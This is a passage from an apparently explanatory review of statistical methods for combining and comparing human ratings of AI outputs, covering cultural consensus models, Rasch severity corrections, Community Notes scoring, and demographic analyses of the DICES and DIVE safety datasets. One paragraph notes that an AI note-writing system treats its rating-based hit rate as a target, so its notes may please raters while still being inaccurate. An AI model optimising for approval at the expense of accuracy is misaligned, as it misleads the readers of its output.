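| Pair | Raw agreement | Corrected agreement | Equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.78 | 0.56 | D_A × D_B |
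| A and C | 0.74 | 0.48 | D_A × D_C |
| B and C | 0.71 | 0.42 | D_B × D_C |

Multiplying the first two corrected figures and dividing by the third cancels D_B and D_C, which leaves D_A² = 0.56 × 0.48/0.42 = 0.64. So D_A is 0.8, D_B is 0.56/0.8 = 0.7, and D_C is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6. This calculation does not require knowing the correct answers. Two raters would not be enough, because they give one equation with two unknowns. With more than three raters there are more equations than unknowns, and software finds the competences that fit best.

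The competences then determine how much weight each rater's answer gets. Rater A knows 80% of the answers and guesses half of the rest correctly, so A is right 90% of the time. B is right 85% of the time and C 80%. If A answers "yes" and the others "no", the probability of those three answers is 0.9 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.027 if "yes" is correct and 0.1 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.068 if "no" is correct, which makes "no" 72% likely. If all three answer "yes", that answer is 99.5% likely.

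Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The competences estimated from agreement correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores, corrected for guessing. The estimated answers were right for 39 of the 40 questions. The one wrong answer was that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, which most of the students believed.

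The method finds what a group believes, whether or not it is true. Van den Bergh, Bogaerts and colleagues (2020) point out in *Cultural Consensus Theory for the evaluation of patients' mental health scores* that competence is also relative to the group. On a questionnaire about politics, the most "competent" left-wing respondent is the one who follows the left-wing consensus most closely.

#### What the model takes for granted

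The model assumes that one set of answers applies to everyone, that raters answer independently, that each rater is equally competent on every question, and that raters who don't know an answer are equally likely to guess any option. In simulations, Romney and colleagues found that differences in question difficulty did little harm to the overall results, but they advised against relying heavily on the estimated answer to any single question.

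Uneven guessing is a serious problem for safety ratings. Suppose three raters each label 90% of replies safe at random, without reading them. Each pair agrees 82% of the time, the corrected agreement is 0.64, and each rater's estimated competence is 0.8, even though none of them read the replies. Romney and colleagues recommend checking the results with covariance, which measures whether two raters label the same replies "unsafe" more often than their overall rates would predict. The covariance between any two of these raters would be about zero.

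Competence estimates are also imprecise when raters share few items. With 40 items in common, a corrected agreement of 0.48 has a standard error of about 0.14, so the differences between A, B and C could easily be due to chance. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) offers a test of whether raters differ in competence, which is worth running before giving some raters more weight.

If the assumptions hold, the method needs few raters. Nine raters with an average competence of 0.7 are enough to settle 95% of yes-or-no questions with at least 99% confidence. With an average competence of 0.5, the method needs 23.

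### Testing for a single consensus

If all the ratings reflect a single set of answers, each corrected agreement between two raters should be the product of their competences, so one list of competences should reproduce the whole table of agreements. Factor analysis checks this by finding the list of numbers, one per rater, that accounts for as much of the table as possible, then a second list that accounts for as much as possible of the remainder, and so on. Each list is a factor, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the table it accounts for. If there is a single consensus, the first eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, and no rater has a clearly negative value on the first factor.

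*N of questions*, a handout from a talk on the method, gives two common criteria. The first eigenvalue should be at least four times the second, and the average value on the first factor, which estimates competence, should be at least 0.5. The students' first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of just over five.

Romney and colleagues also give an example in which the data fail the test for a single consensus. People in a Guatemalan town sorted 27 diseases by whether they were contagious, and again by whether they needed hot or cold medicine. For contagion, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%. For hot and cold medicine, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative values on the first factor. The researchers then analysed the other 12 people separately, in case they shared a consensus of their own, but again found no dominant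 factor. A failed test can therefore mean either that there are two consensuses or that there is none.

Passing the test is weaker evidence of a single consensus than it looks. In the next table, 20 raters answer yes-or-no questions, each with a competence of 0.8 measured against their own camp's answers. The eigenvalues are what a very large number of questions would produce.

| Size of the two camps | Share of questions on which the camps' answers match | First two eigenvalues | Ratio |
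|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 50% (as expected by chance) | 6.4 and 6.4 | 1 |
| 10 and 10 | 80% | 10.2 and 2.6 | 4 |
| 18 and 2 | 50% | 11.5 and 1.3 | 9 |

The test detects two equal camps with unrelated answers. But two equal camps that hold opposite views on a fifth of the questions just meet the criterion for a single consensus, and so does a majority of 18 raters with two dissenters. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014) also warn in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* that an additional group may not produce its own factor if it is small or if its answers resemble the main group's.

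People who rate chatbots probably resemble the camps in the middle row. Nearly everyone dislikes gibberish and invented facts, and raters split on a minority of items, such as jokes or politics. An analyst should therefore repeat the test on the items that look contested, if enough raters rated the same ones. Checking each rater's value on the first factor also helps. The two dissenters in the bottom row would have values of zero, a clear sign that the consensus does not include them. Lacy and Snodgrass (2016) propose an alternative to the eigenvalue ratio as a measure of fit in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*.

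### Models with several consensuses

Anders and colleagues extend the theory to continuous scores and to several groups, each with its own answers, with every rater belonging to one group. The model also estimates how far each rater shifts scores up or down and how much of the scale they use, so that a severe rater isn't mistaken for one who disagrees. The expected correlation between two raters is the product of three correlations: each rater's correlation with their own group's answers, and the correlation between the two groups' answers. If both raters belong to the same group, the last term is 1, and the formula has the same form as in the original theory.

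The analyst has to choose the number of groups. Anders and colleagues suggest fitting the model with one group, then two, then three, and generating artificial ratings from each fitted version. The right number is the smallest one for which the artificial ratings have the same pattern of eigenvalues as the real ones. They tested this on simulated ratings of 30 items by three groups of 20 people, a favourable test because the data came from the model itself. Versions with one or two groups could not reproduce the pattern, and the version with three put all 60 people in the right group.

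The model puts each person in one group for all items, but someone may agree with one group about religion and with the other about humour. The model also forms the groups from the ratings alone, so a separate analysis is needed to test whether they correspond to age, country or anything else about the raters.

### Separating quality from severity

When ratings are scores, severity is often a bigger nuisance than guessing, and it can push alpha close to zero even if raters rank the outputs similarly. Organisations that mark essays and spoken exams have long corrected for it with models named after the statistician Georg Rasch. In the many-facet version,

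log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold_k.

P_k is the probability that a rater gives an output the score k on some criterion, such as coherence. Difficulty is how hard it is to score well on that criterion, and the threshold is how hard it is to get from k − 1 to k. Suppose quality minus difficulty minus the threshold for a 5 equals 1. A rater with severity 0 is then e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely to give a 5 as a 4. A rater with severity 1 is equally likely to give either, and one with severity 2 is 2.7 times as likely to give a 4 as a 5. Thresholds can differ between raters, which allows for people who avoid the ends of the scale.

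*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied this model to summaries of news articles from an OpenAI study. Fifteen trained raters had scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 versions of language models, human writers, and a rule that copied the first three sentences of the article. T5 had the highest raw average of the language models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback came first, ahead of T5 and the human writers. The paper concludes that some models had looked good only because lenient raters scored them.

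The study's design casts doubt on that conclusion. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they rated, so a lenient rater should have raised every source's scores about equally. The researchers also fitted the model separately for each source, because they could not estimate a version that included all of them. Each fit has its own zero point, and the paper doesn't explain how it made the quality estimates comparable. The new ranking may therefore come from the method rather than the summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the work a proof of concept.

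Their findings about individual raters are more convincing. Three raters were severe for most sources and three were lenient. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale far more than the others, which is useful to know before the next round of ratings.

Rasch-type models are most useful when different people rate different outputs, provided their assignments overlap enough to connect them all. But these models give each output a single quality score. A reply that gets five 1s and five 5s still comes out as mediocre, and the split shows up only as poor model fit for that reply.

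### Support that viewpoints don't explain

The scoring model behind Community Notes takes account of differences in viewpoint. In this programme, contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts on X, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if its score passes a threshold. The programme's researchers introduced the approach in *Birdwatch* (2022), which takes its title from the programme's original name. In its basic form, the model predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

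r_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and i_u is the rater's generosity, the opposite of severity. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's slant is f_n. The model estimates both from the ratings, without data on raters' politics. The note's score is i_n, the support that viewpoints don't explain. Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that in practice f_u closely follows political leaning, with negative values for the left and positive ones for the right.

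Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and ten have a viewpoint of +1, all are equally generous, and μ is 0.5.

| | Helpful, according to the 90 | Helpful, according to the 10 | Overall | Slant (f_n) | Score (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 100% | 0% | 90% | −0.5 | 0 |
| Broadly liked note | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.3 |

The partisan note has more support overall, but its slant accounts for all of that support. The broadly liked note scores higher because it has support from both sides.

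The real model also pulls each score towards zero, most strongly for notes with few ratings. If the pull had the weight of five ratings, a note whose score would otherwise be 0.3 would get 0.15 after five ratings and 0.27 after 50. This keeps a few enthusiastic early raters from getting a note published, but it makes scores hard to compare between notes with different numbers of ratings.

#### AI-written notes

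*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that language models should write notes while people remain the only judges of them. X has allowed this since September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme at SpaceXAI, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that AI writers have helped raise the number of notes shown per day by 86%. The AI writer they describe produced 52% of the notes that raters found helpful during most of June 2026, and its notes received 22% of all ratings.

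X limits how many notes an AI writer may submit based on its hit rate, which is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by all the notes that count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Miller and colleagues' system uses models trained on past ratings to choose posts and reject weak drafts, and it deletes notes that are getting poor ratings. The hit rate is therefore a target as well as a measurement. A high hit rate shows that the system predicts raters well, but its notes may still be inaccurate.

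Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Only 13% of the AI notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 18% of the human ones. But X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the AI notes usually came later and had a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for human notes. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher, with an average of 0.21 against 0.18.

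The AI notes' advantage was much smaller among raters on the right, although the study describes the notes as more popular across the political spectrum. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated gap in individual ratings was 0.098 among neutral raters, 0.095 on the left and 0.012 on the right.

The Community Notes model handles the main political divide among its raters well. But because it uses a single number for viewpoint, it won't capture a disagreement between experts and laypeople that has nothing to do with politics.

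### When a minority view becomes an error

The main objection to these models is that they can count a minority's considered opinion as a mistake. Models differ in how they handle such opinions.

| Model | What it estimates for each item | What it estimates for each rater | How a lasting minority view appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene, STABLEVAL | Probabilities for one true label | Error table | Errors |
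| Cultural consensus, one group | One shared answer | Competence | Low competence |
| Cultural consensus, several groups | One answer per group | Group and competence | Another consensus, if the group is distinct and large enough |
| Many-facet Rasch | One quality | Severity and thresholds | Poor fit |
| Community Notes | Score and slant | Generosity and viewpoint | Slant, if it follows the main divide |

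Suppose people divide 70–30 over whether a joke is acceptable, and ten raters split 7–3. A model that assumes a true label may treat each rater as being right 70% of the time. If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of "acceptable" are (0.7/0.3)⁷⁻³, or about 30 to 1, so the model is 97% certain. With 100 raters and the same split, it is almost completely certain. These probabilities assume that there is one true label, and readers can easily mistake them for the share of people who find the joke acceptable. The assumption can also affect results for other items, because the model gives raters who often differ from the majority less weight on every other item, including those on which they are right and the majority is wrong.

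Bonagiri and colleagues warn that consensus models like theirs could obscure genuine minority perspectives. Romney and colleagues wrote in 1986 that "preference" data would need a different kind of model from theirs.

Defenders can reply that the assumption of a single answer can be tested, as the Guatemalan data show. Han and colleagues used another test, which generates artificial ratings from the fitted model and compares them with the real ones. They applied it to about 4,000 dental X-rays that the same five dentists had checked for early tooth decay. The Dawid–Skene model reproduced how often each dentist reported decay, but it predicted too much disagreement on individual X-rays. A model in which some X-rays are harder to judge than others fitted well. On a second dataset, in which crowdworkers judged whether one sentence follows from another, none of the 18 models tested reproduced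 the votes per item well.

Simple majority vote gives no such warning, so the reply is somewhat persuasive. But a test of fit only shows that something is wrong, not what. The dentists' data seem to have failed the test because some X-rays were hard to judge, not because groups of dentists had different standards. A good fit can also be misleading. If a few dentists used a stricter definition of decay, the borderline X-rays would be classed as "hard", and the model might fit well despite the two definitions.

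Hidden repeats help distinguish a minority view from a lack of knowledge. Romney and colleagues describe a study by the anthropologist Boster, who asked Aguaruna people to name the manioc plants in a garden. Those who agreed most with the others were also the most consistent when Boster asked them again, as one would expect if the rest were partly guessing. A rater with low estimated competence who gives the same answers every time is probably not guessing, and the analyst should ask for the rater's reasons before giving those ratings less weight.

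## Comparing groups of raters

When several raters share a minority view, an analyst will want to know what else they have in common. In one test conversation, a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the person returns. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The researchers suggest that generations of racist violence made Black raters more sensitive to it.

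The explanation is plausible, but the 34-point gap is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Each group has so few people that the gap has a standard error of about 14 points. The conversation is also one of 350, and a handful of those would show a gap this large by chance even if the groups didn't differ. A test for group differences therefore has to use all the items.

### The DICES conversations

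The example comes from DICES, a dataset of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes its two parts. In DICES-990, 173 raters in the United States and India each rated some of 990 conversations. In DICES-350, 123 raters in the United States each rated all 350 conversations, so differences between groups can't come from their having rated different conversations. Half of the 350 already had a "safe" label and half an "unsafe" one.

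The 16 questions in DICES-350 covered harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. Analysts usually combine each rater's answers into one verdict on the conversation, which is "unsafe" if the rater answered "unsafe" to any question.

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 raters, of whom 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Homan and colleagues also flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, which risks removing a minority view before anyone compares the groups.

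### Agreement within and across groups

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) compares how much the members of a group agree with each other and how much they agree with everyone else. It measures agreement within the group using Krippendorff's alpha, calculated from the members' ratings alone.

Cross-replication reliability (XRR) measures agreement between groups of raters. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo devised it in *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021) to compare people in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur who had judged the same videos of facial expressions. Its formula has the same form as alpha's, 1 − D_o/D_e, but each pair of ratings compared contains one from each group. When the ratings are categorical and each group has one rater, XRR equals Cohen's kappa.

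The group association index is the ratio of the two:

index = alpha within the group / XRR between the group and everyone else.

Suppose two groups rate ten replies, and the raters within each group agree on every reply. The first group calls replies 1 to 5 unsafe, and the second calls replies 1 to 4 and reply 6 unsafe. Raters from different groups disagree on 2 of the 10 replies and would be expected to disagree on 5 by chance, so XRR is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. Alpha within each group is 1, so the index is 1/0.6 = 1.67.

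An index of 1 means that members agree with each other about as much as they agree with outsiders. An index above 1 means that they agree more with each other, and an index below 1 means that they agree less. An index below 1 can occur if the group contains opposing camps or if some members rate erratically. In that case, knowing that someone belongs to the group doesn't help much to predict how they will rate.

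XRR is hard to interpret alone because a group whose members disagree with each other can't agree much with another group either. If two groups have identical average views but alpha is only 0.2 within each, XRR will also be about 0.2. Wong and colleagues also divide XRR by the square root of the product of the two alphas to correct for this. Here the result is 0.2/√(0.2 × 0.2) = 1, which correctly indicates that the groups have the same average views.

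### Testing the index

A small group can have a high index by luck. Standard significance tests assume independent ratings, but each DICES-350 rater supplied 350 of them. Prabhakaran and colleagues use a permutation test instead:

1. Calculate the index for the real group, such as the nine White men.
2. Shuffle the demographic profiles among the 104 raters, so that each person keeps their ratings but gets someone else's race, gender and age.
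3. Calculate the index for the nine people who now count as White men.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often the shuffled index is more extreme than the real one.

If 30 of 10,000 shuffles give a higher index than the real group's, the p-value is 0.003. Every shuffled group has nine members, like the real one, so the test accounts for the group's small size.

Testing many groups creates a second problem, because some will appear to differ by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises along the list. For 20 tests at the 5% level, the limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and so on up to 0.05. The analyst finds the last p-value within its limit and accepts that result and all those before it. The correction aims to keep false results to no more than 5% of those accepted, on average.

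### How few results survive in DICES-350

Prabhakaran and colleagues tested 20 groups, defined by age, gender, race, or race and gender together. The table lists the six whose index had a p-value below 0.05 before the correction.

| Group | People | Alpha within the group | XRR with everyone else | Index | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 | Yes |
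| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 | No |
| All Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 | No |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 | No |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 | No |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 | No |

Only the result for White men remains significant after the correction. The four multiracial women had an even lower index than the Asian women, at 0.31, but it was not significant even before the correction because the index varies so much between random groups of four.

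Six results out of 20 is still more than chance would usually produce. The test counts only shuffles on the side where the real value falls, so about one group in ten, or two in 20, would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. Some of the other five differences may well be real, but the data aren't enough to tell which.

The index also combines how much a group's views differ from other raters' with how much its members agree with each other, and the formula from Wong and colleagues can separate the two. Alpha among the other raters was probably about 0.17, since it was 0.187 for men and 0.160 for women. Dividing the White men's XRR by √(0.218 × 0.17) gives 0.90, so their average views differed somewhat from everyone else's. They also agreed with each other more than most raters did, which contributes about as much to the index of 1.26 as the difference in views. They chose "safe" nearly three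 times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often for all raters.

For Asian women, the same calculation gives 1.2. A value above 1 can only be estimation error, so there is no sign that their average views differed from other people's. Their index of 0.54 is low because they disagreed with each other, so it is not evidence of a distinctive Asian female perspective.

A larger pool of raters gives clearer results. In D3code, the international collection of offensiveness ratings from 4,309 raters, the index remained significant after the correction for ten groups, mostly defined by region or by region and age. The highest index was 2.2, for people over 50 in the region labelled "Sinosphere". But their alpha was only 0.137 and their XRR 0.061. A ratio of two small numbers can look large even when the difference between them is small, so it helps to report both alpha and XRR with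 the index.

Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest using the highest index on each dimension to decide which kinds of diversity to recruit for. In DICES-350, the highest index is 1.26 for race combined with gender and 1.14 for race alone. This comparison favours dimensions with many small groups, because the highest of many noisy values tends to be high by chance.

### DIVE

DIVE, a newer dataset from Google, is better suited to comparing groups. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, collected ratings of 1,000 prompts, each paired with the image a model generated from it. After quality checks, 637 raters remained, in 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 pairs, and people from 20 to 30 of the groups rated each pair. Raters scored how harmful they found the pair, from "not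 at all" to "completely", and how harmful they thought others would find it.

Overall reliability was 0.24. Rastogi and colleagues chose pairs that had divided earlier raters, so this figure does not measure agreement about images in general. Each candidate pair already had six verdicts, one from the person who submitted it as unsafe and five from raters trained in safety policy. For each topic and type of harm, the researchers took pairs with a 3–3 split first, then those with the next most even splits.

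One way to compare two groups of raters is to estimate the probability that a rater from one group gives a higher score than a rater from the other. A probability of 0.5 means that neither group tends to give higher scores.

| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women score higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters score higher than White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Generation Z scores higher than Generation X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

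All the differences are statistically significant but small. The largest, 0.57, corresponds to about a quarter of a standard deviation if scores follow a normal distribution. Race would then explain about 1.5% of the variance in scores among equal numbers of Black and White raters. The age difference is negligible and is statistically significant only because there were 31,980 responses.

Rastogi and colleagues also calculated the group association index for 41 groups. It was significant for 12 before the correction and for three afterwards: all Black raters (1.12), Black millennials (1.30) and Black members of Generation Z (1.39). The two narrower groups were therefore more cohesive than Black raters overall, though Black members of Generation X had an index of only 1.06.

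### Separating people from their groups

The index considers one group at a time, so it can't tell whether a difference comes from race, from age or from a few unusual individuals. A multilevel model estimates these together. In its simplest form, rater i's score for item j is

score = α + u_i + c_j + β × group_i + error.

Here α is the overall average, u_i is the rater's own tendency to score high or low, and c_j is the item's tendency to be scored high or low. The variable group_i is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, so β is the average difference between members and everyone else.

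Without the term u_i, 50 ratings from one woman count as if they came from 50 women, which makes the estimated effect of gender look far more certain than it is. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) included the term in a reanalysis of POPQUORN, in which 262 people gave 13,036 ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were. An earlier analysis without it had found demographic effects. Maurer and colleagues found none that held for comments in general, and they suggest that the added term may be the reason. In a hate speech dataset, they found no effect of any single trait, but a strong effect of age and ideology in combination. Older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, while the reverse was true of liberals. Their method pushes small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it may have missed some.

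To measure how much demographics explain, an analyst can fit the model with and without the group terms and compare the variance of u_i. If adding the group terms reduces the variance from 0.50 to 0.45, demographics explain 10% of the variance in severity between raters.

Published figures on demographic differences are often hard to interpret. Homan and colleagues fitted multilevel models to both parts of DICES, with 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. Rater and conversation identity explained 59% of the variance, and adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this only to 60%. The one-point rise understates the role of demographics because the rater term already accounted for any demographic differences. Without the rater and conversation terms, the added variables explained 28%. This figure overstates their role because phase was linked to the largest differences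 in ratings, and the third phase used different conversations from the first two.

Models like this can also include combinations of traits. Homan and colleagues found no clear differences by race or gender alone. But South Asian women were less likely than White raters to call a conversation safe, and the odds of East Asian women calling one unsafe were about half those of White men. This might explain why Asian women agreed so little in DICES-350, which puts South Asian and East Asian raters in a single "Asian" category.

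Small categories remain a problem even in a good model. One of the largest racial differences was for the category "Other", whose members were an estimated 2.6 times as likely as White raters to give an answer other than "safe". The category contained seven people who did not share a culture: four from Middle Eastern or North African backgrounds, two who had declined to state their race and one who had chosen "other".

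Chance differences in who rates which items can also produce false effects. In the hate speech data, Hindu raters seemed to react differently to comments with slang and misspellings. Maurer and colleagues checked the items and found that more Hindu raters had happened to get such comments, and had mostly judged them not hateful.

A good safeguard is to split the raters at random and analyse each half separately. Maurer and colleagues did this with D3code, and only about half of the effects they found appeared in both halves, even though each half had around 2,000 people. Presumably even fewer effects would replicate in a dataset with 104 raters.

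### The case against demographic grouping

*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) pointed out that many studies report that age or race affects ratings without measuring how much of the variation it explains. When researchers do measure it, the share is usually small. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the variation between raters. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), where people judged whether tweets were sexist, differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variance, leaving 8% for demographics and everything else.

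Another test is whether demographics help predict a new person's ratings. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 Americans from five datasets, including DICES-350. One version received only the text, a second also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, and a third received the text and a code that identified the rater.

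When the model had seen other ratings by the same people, demographics improved its predictions a little and the code improved them much more. With new raters, demographics made almost no difference. The earlier gain came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, so the model had used the traits to identify individuals. This is strong evidence that these four traits predict little on these tasks, though 104 people is a small sample for learning how groups rate chatbot safety.

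Critics also warn against the ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. In the lynching conversation, someone who assumed that every Black rater had answered "unsafe" would be wrong about 30% of them. Even for the largest difference between groups in DIVE, a White rater has about a 43% chance of giving a higher score than a Black rater, if ties count as half. A developer who adjusts a chatbot to a user's race will therefore often move it away from what that user wants.

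### The defenders' reply

Defenders answer that the effect depends on the task. *Beyond Consensus* concludes that group identity matters mainly for socially charged judgments and much less for tasks such as rating how similar two words are. The effect varies even among charged judgments. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found a strong demographic signal in ratings of toxic comments but a weak one in DICES.

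They also argue that an average over all items hides differences on the few that matter most to a group. Maurer and colleagues found signs of this in D3code, where women tended to give higher scores than men to comments containing slurs about prostitution. In DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five from one ethnic group and panels of five from everyone else. Of 450 images chosen to test for bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) as biased that the other panels usually passed. That is a large share if a developer relies on panels of five to catch biased images. Randomly chosen groups would also differ on some borderline images, so the figure needs to be compared with the same figure for shuffled groups.

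Group differences can also change how models rank. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), by contrast, found that people aged 25 to 64 gave broadly similar ratings to models' marketing ideas. The youngest and oldest groups seemed to differ, but each supplied fewer than 200 judgments, so this may have been noise. Ranks also exaggerate small differences between models with similar scores.

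A third reply is that most studies measure too few traits. In *iNews* (2025), people rated how strongly news posts affected them. The posts alone explained 13.1% of the variance in ratings, and adding a long list of personal characteristics raised this to 28.6%. A model given each rater's identity reached 31.7%, so the characteristics captured most of the differences between people. But a long list can also identify individuals, as in Orlikowski and colleagues' experiment, so the test would be whether the list predicts the ratings of new people.

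Aroyo et al. and Rastogi et al. both use demographics as a stand-in for experiences that are hard to measure directly. Demographics have the practical advantage that a project can recruit raters by age or ethnicity before anyone has rated anything.

The critics are right that demographics are a poor guide to what one person will say, and this counts against using them to simulate or personalise. But the defenders' best evidence concerns whether a panel that leaves out a group will miss problems that the group would notice. A trait that explains 1% of the variance overall can still matter for finding those problems. This is a good reason to recruit widely and check the results by group, but not to describe any group as having a single view.

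### Grouping people by how they rate

An analyst can also group raters by their ratings. Models with several consensuses do this, but they work best when many people have rated the same items. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does not depend on this overlap. A language model uses some of a person's ratings to write a short description of the values behind them, such as "High tolerance for offensive language". A second model uses the description to predict the person's other ratings.

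The researchers formed groups by searching 100 of these descriptions for the two, four or eight that best predicted everyone's ratings when each person was assigned to the closest one. They then assigned each new rater in the same way, using some of that person's ratings, and tested the predictions on the rest.

In DICES-990, two groups captured 60% of the predictive information in people's own earlier ratings, and did better than grouping people by country, the best demographic variable. One group tolerated offensive language and the other reacted strongly to it. When people were divided into four groups, each group had a similar mix of demographic backgrounds. In a survey of Americans' political opinions, the groups largely matched liberals and conservatives, although the model had no information about anyone's politics. The method can therefore find a demographic divide when there is a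 strong one.

The comparison with demographics is a little unfair, since people's ratings should predict their other ratings better than their country does. The two main groups in DICES also seem to differ mostly in severity. Before concluding that such groups have different values, an analyst should check whether they still differ after correcting for severity and whether they rank the conversations differently.

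Groups based on ratings can't guide the recruitment of people who have not rated anything yet, so it makes sense to use demographic groups as well. A project can recruit across demographic groups, then group the raters by their ratings and check whether the two groupings match. It should choose the demographic comparisons before seeing the results and recruit enough people for them. A project needs about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap between two groups on a single yes-or-no item. With ten or so raters on each set of replies, as in Community Alignment, an analyst can compare groups only across many items.

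## Reporting disagreement instead of averaging it away

Most reports of human ratings give each model one average score. An average hides disagreement among raters and can rank two models in the wrong order, even when every rater is careful.

### Why scores don't add up across people

Averaging ratings treats a point from one rater as worth the same as a point from another. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) uses economic theory to show when this fails. On a scale from 0 to 100, for example, one rater may score everything between 0 and 10 and another everything between 90 and 100. Averaging is sound if raters agree on the best and worst possible outputs and give them the same top and bottom scores. Translation comes close to this because raters can see a correct and an incorrect translation as reference points, but nobody can say what the best possible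 story or conversation would be.

Suppose three raters score two stories.

| Rater | Story X | Story Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 45 |
| B | 55 | 45 |
| C | 5 | 95 |
| Mean | 38 | 62 |

Two of the three raters prefer story X, but story Y has a much higher mean score. Rater C may feel nine times as strongly as the others or may just use more of the scale, and the scores don't show which. Correcting for severity makes no difference, because each rater's average is 50. Rescaling everyone's scores to the same range would put X ahead, but this assumes that all three feel equally strongly.

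Rounding to whole-number scores can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a rater's opinion of a reply is a number from 0 to 5, which the rater rounds up to get a score. Model X's replies are all worth 3.0, so they all score 3. Half of model Y's replies are worth 2.1 and half are worth 3.1, so they score 3 and 4. X is better on average (3.0 against 2.6), but Y has the higher mean score (3.5 against 3). This can happen only when the models are less than a point apart, as they often are when developers compare a new model with the previous best.

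Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested average ratings on stories written by people and by GPT-3, an early language model that came in several sizes. They expected raters to prefer each size to the next smallest, to prefer human stories to the smallest model's, and to see no difference between human stories and the largest model's. Averages of scores from 1 to 5 matched two of these five expectations. All five held when raters instead read some stories from two sources and estimated how likely they were to prefer one source to the other. The ends of this scale mean the same thing to every rater, since 0 is never and 1 is always. But Ethayarajh and Jurafsky still averaged the probabilities across raters, which would also hide a split among them.

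Counting raters avoids the problem of unequal points on the rating scale. The statement "Eleven of 20 raters found this reply acceptable" is true even if the 20 have different standards.

### Measuring a split

An analyst can compute three measures from such counts and compare them across items. Let p_c be the share of human ratings in category c, and q_c the share that a model predicts.

- Entropy measures how divided the raters are: −Σ p_c log₂ p_c. It is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if raters split evenly between two categories.
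- Total variation, which the simulations of rating budgets also used, is ½ Σ |p_c − q_c|. It is the share of ratings that would have to change category to match the prediction.
- Jensen–Shannon distance also compares a prediction with the ratings. Let m_c be the midpoint of p_c and q_c. The distance is the square root of ½ Σ p_c log₂(p_c/m_c) + ½ Σ q_c log₂(q_c/m_c), and runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap.

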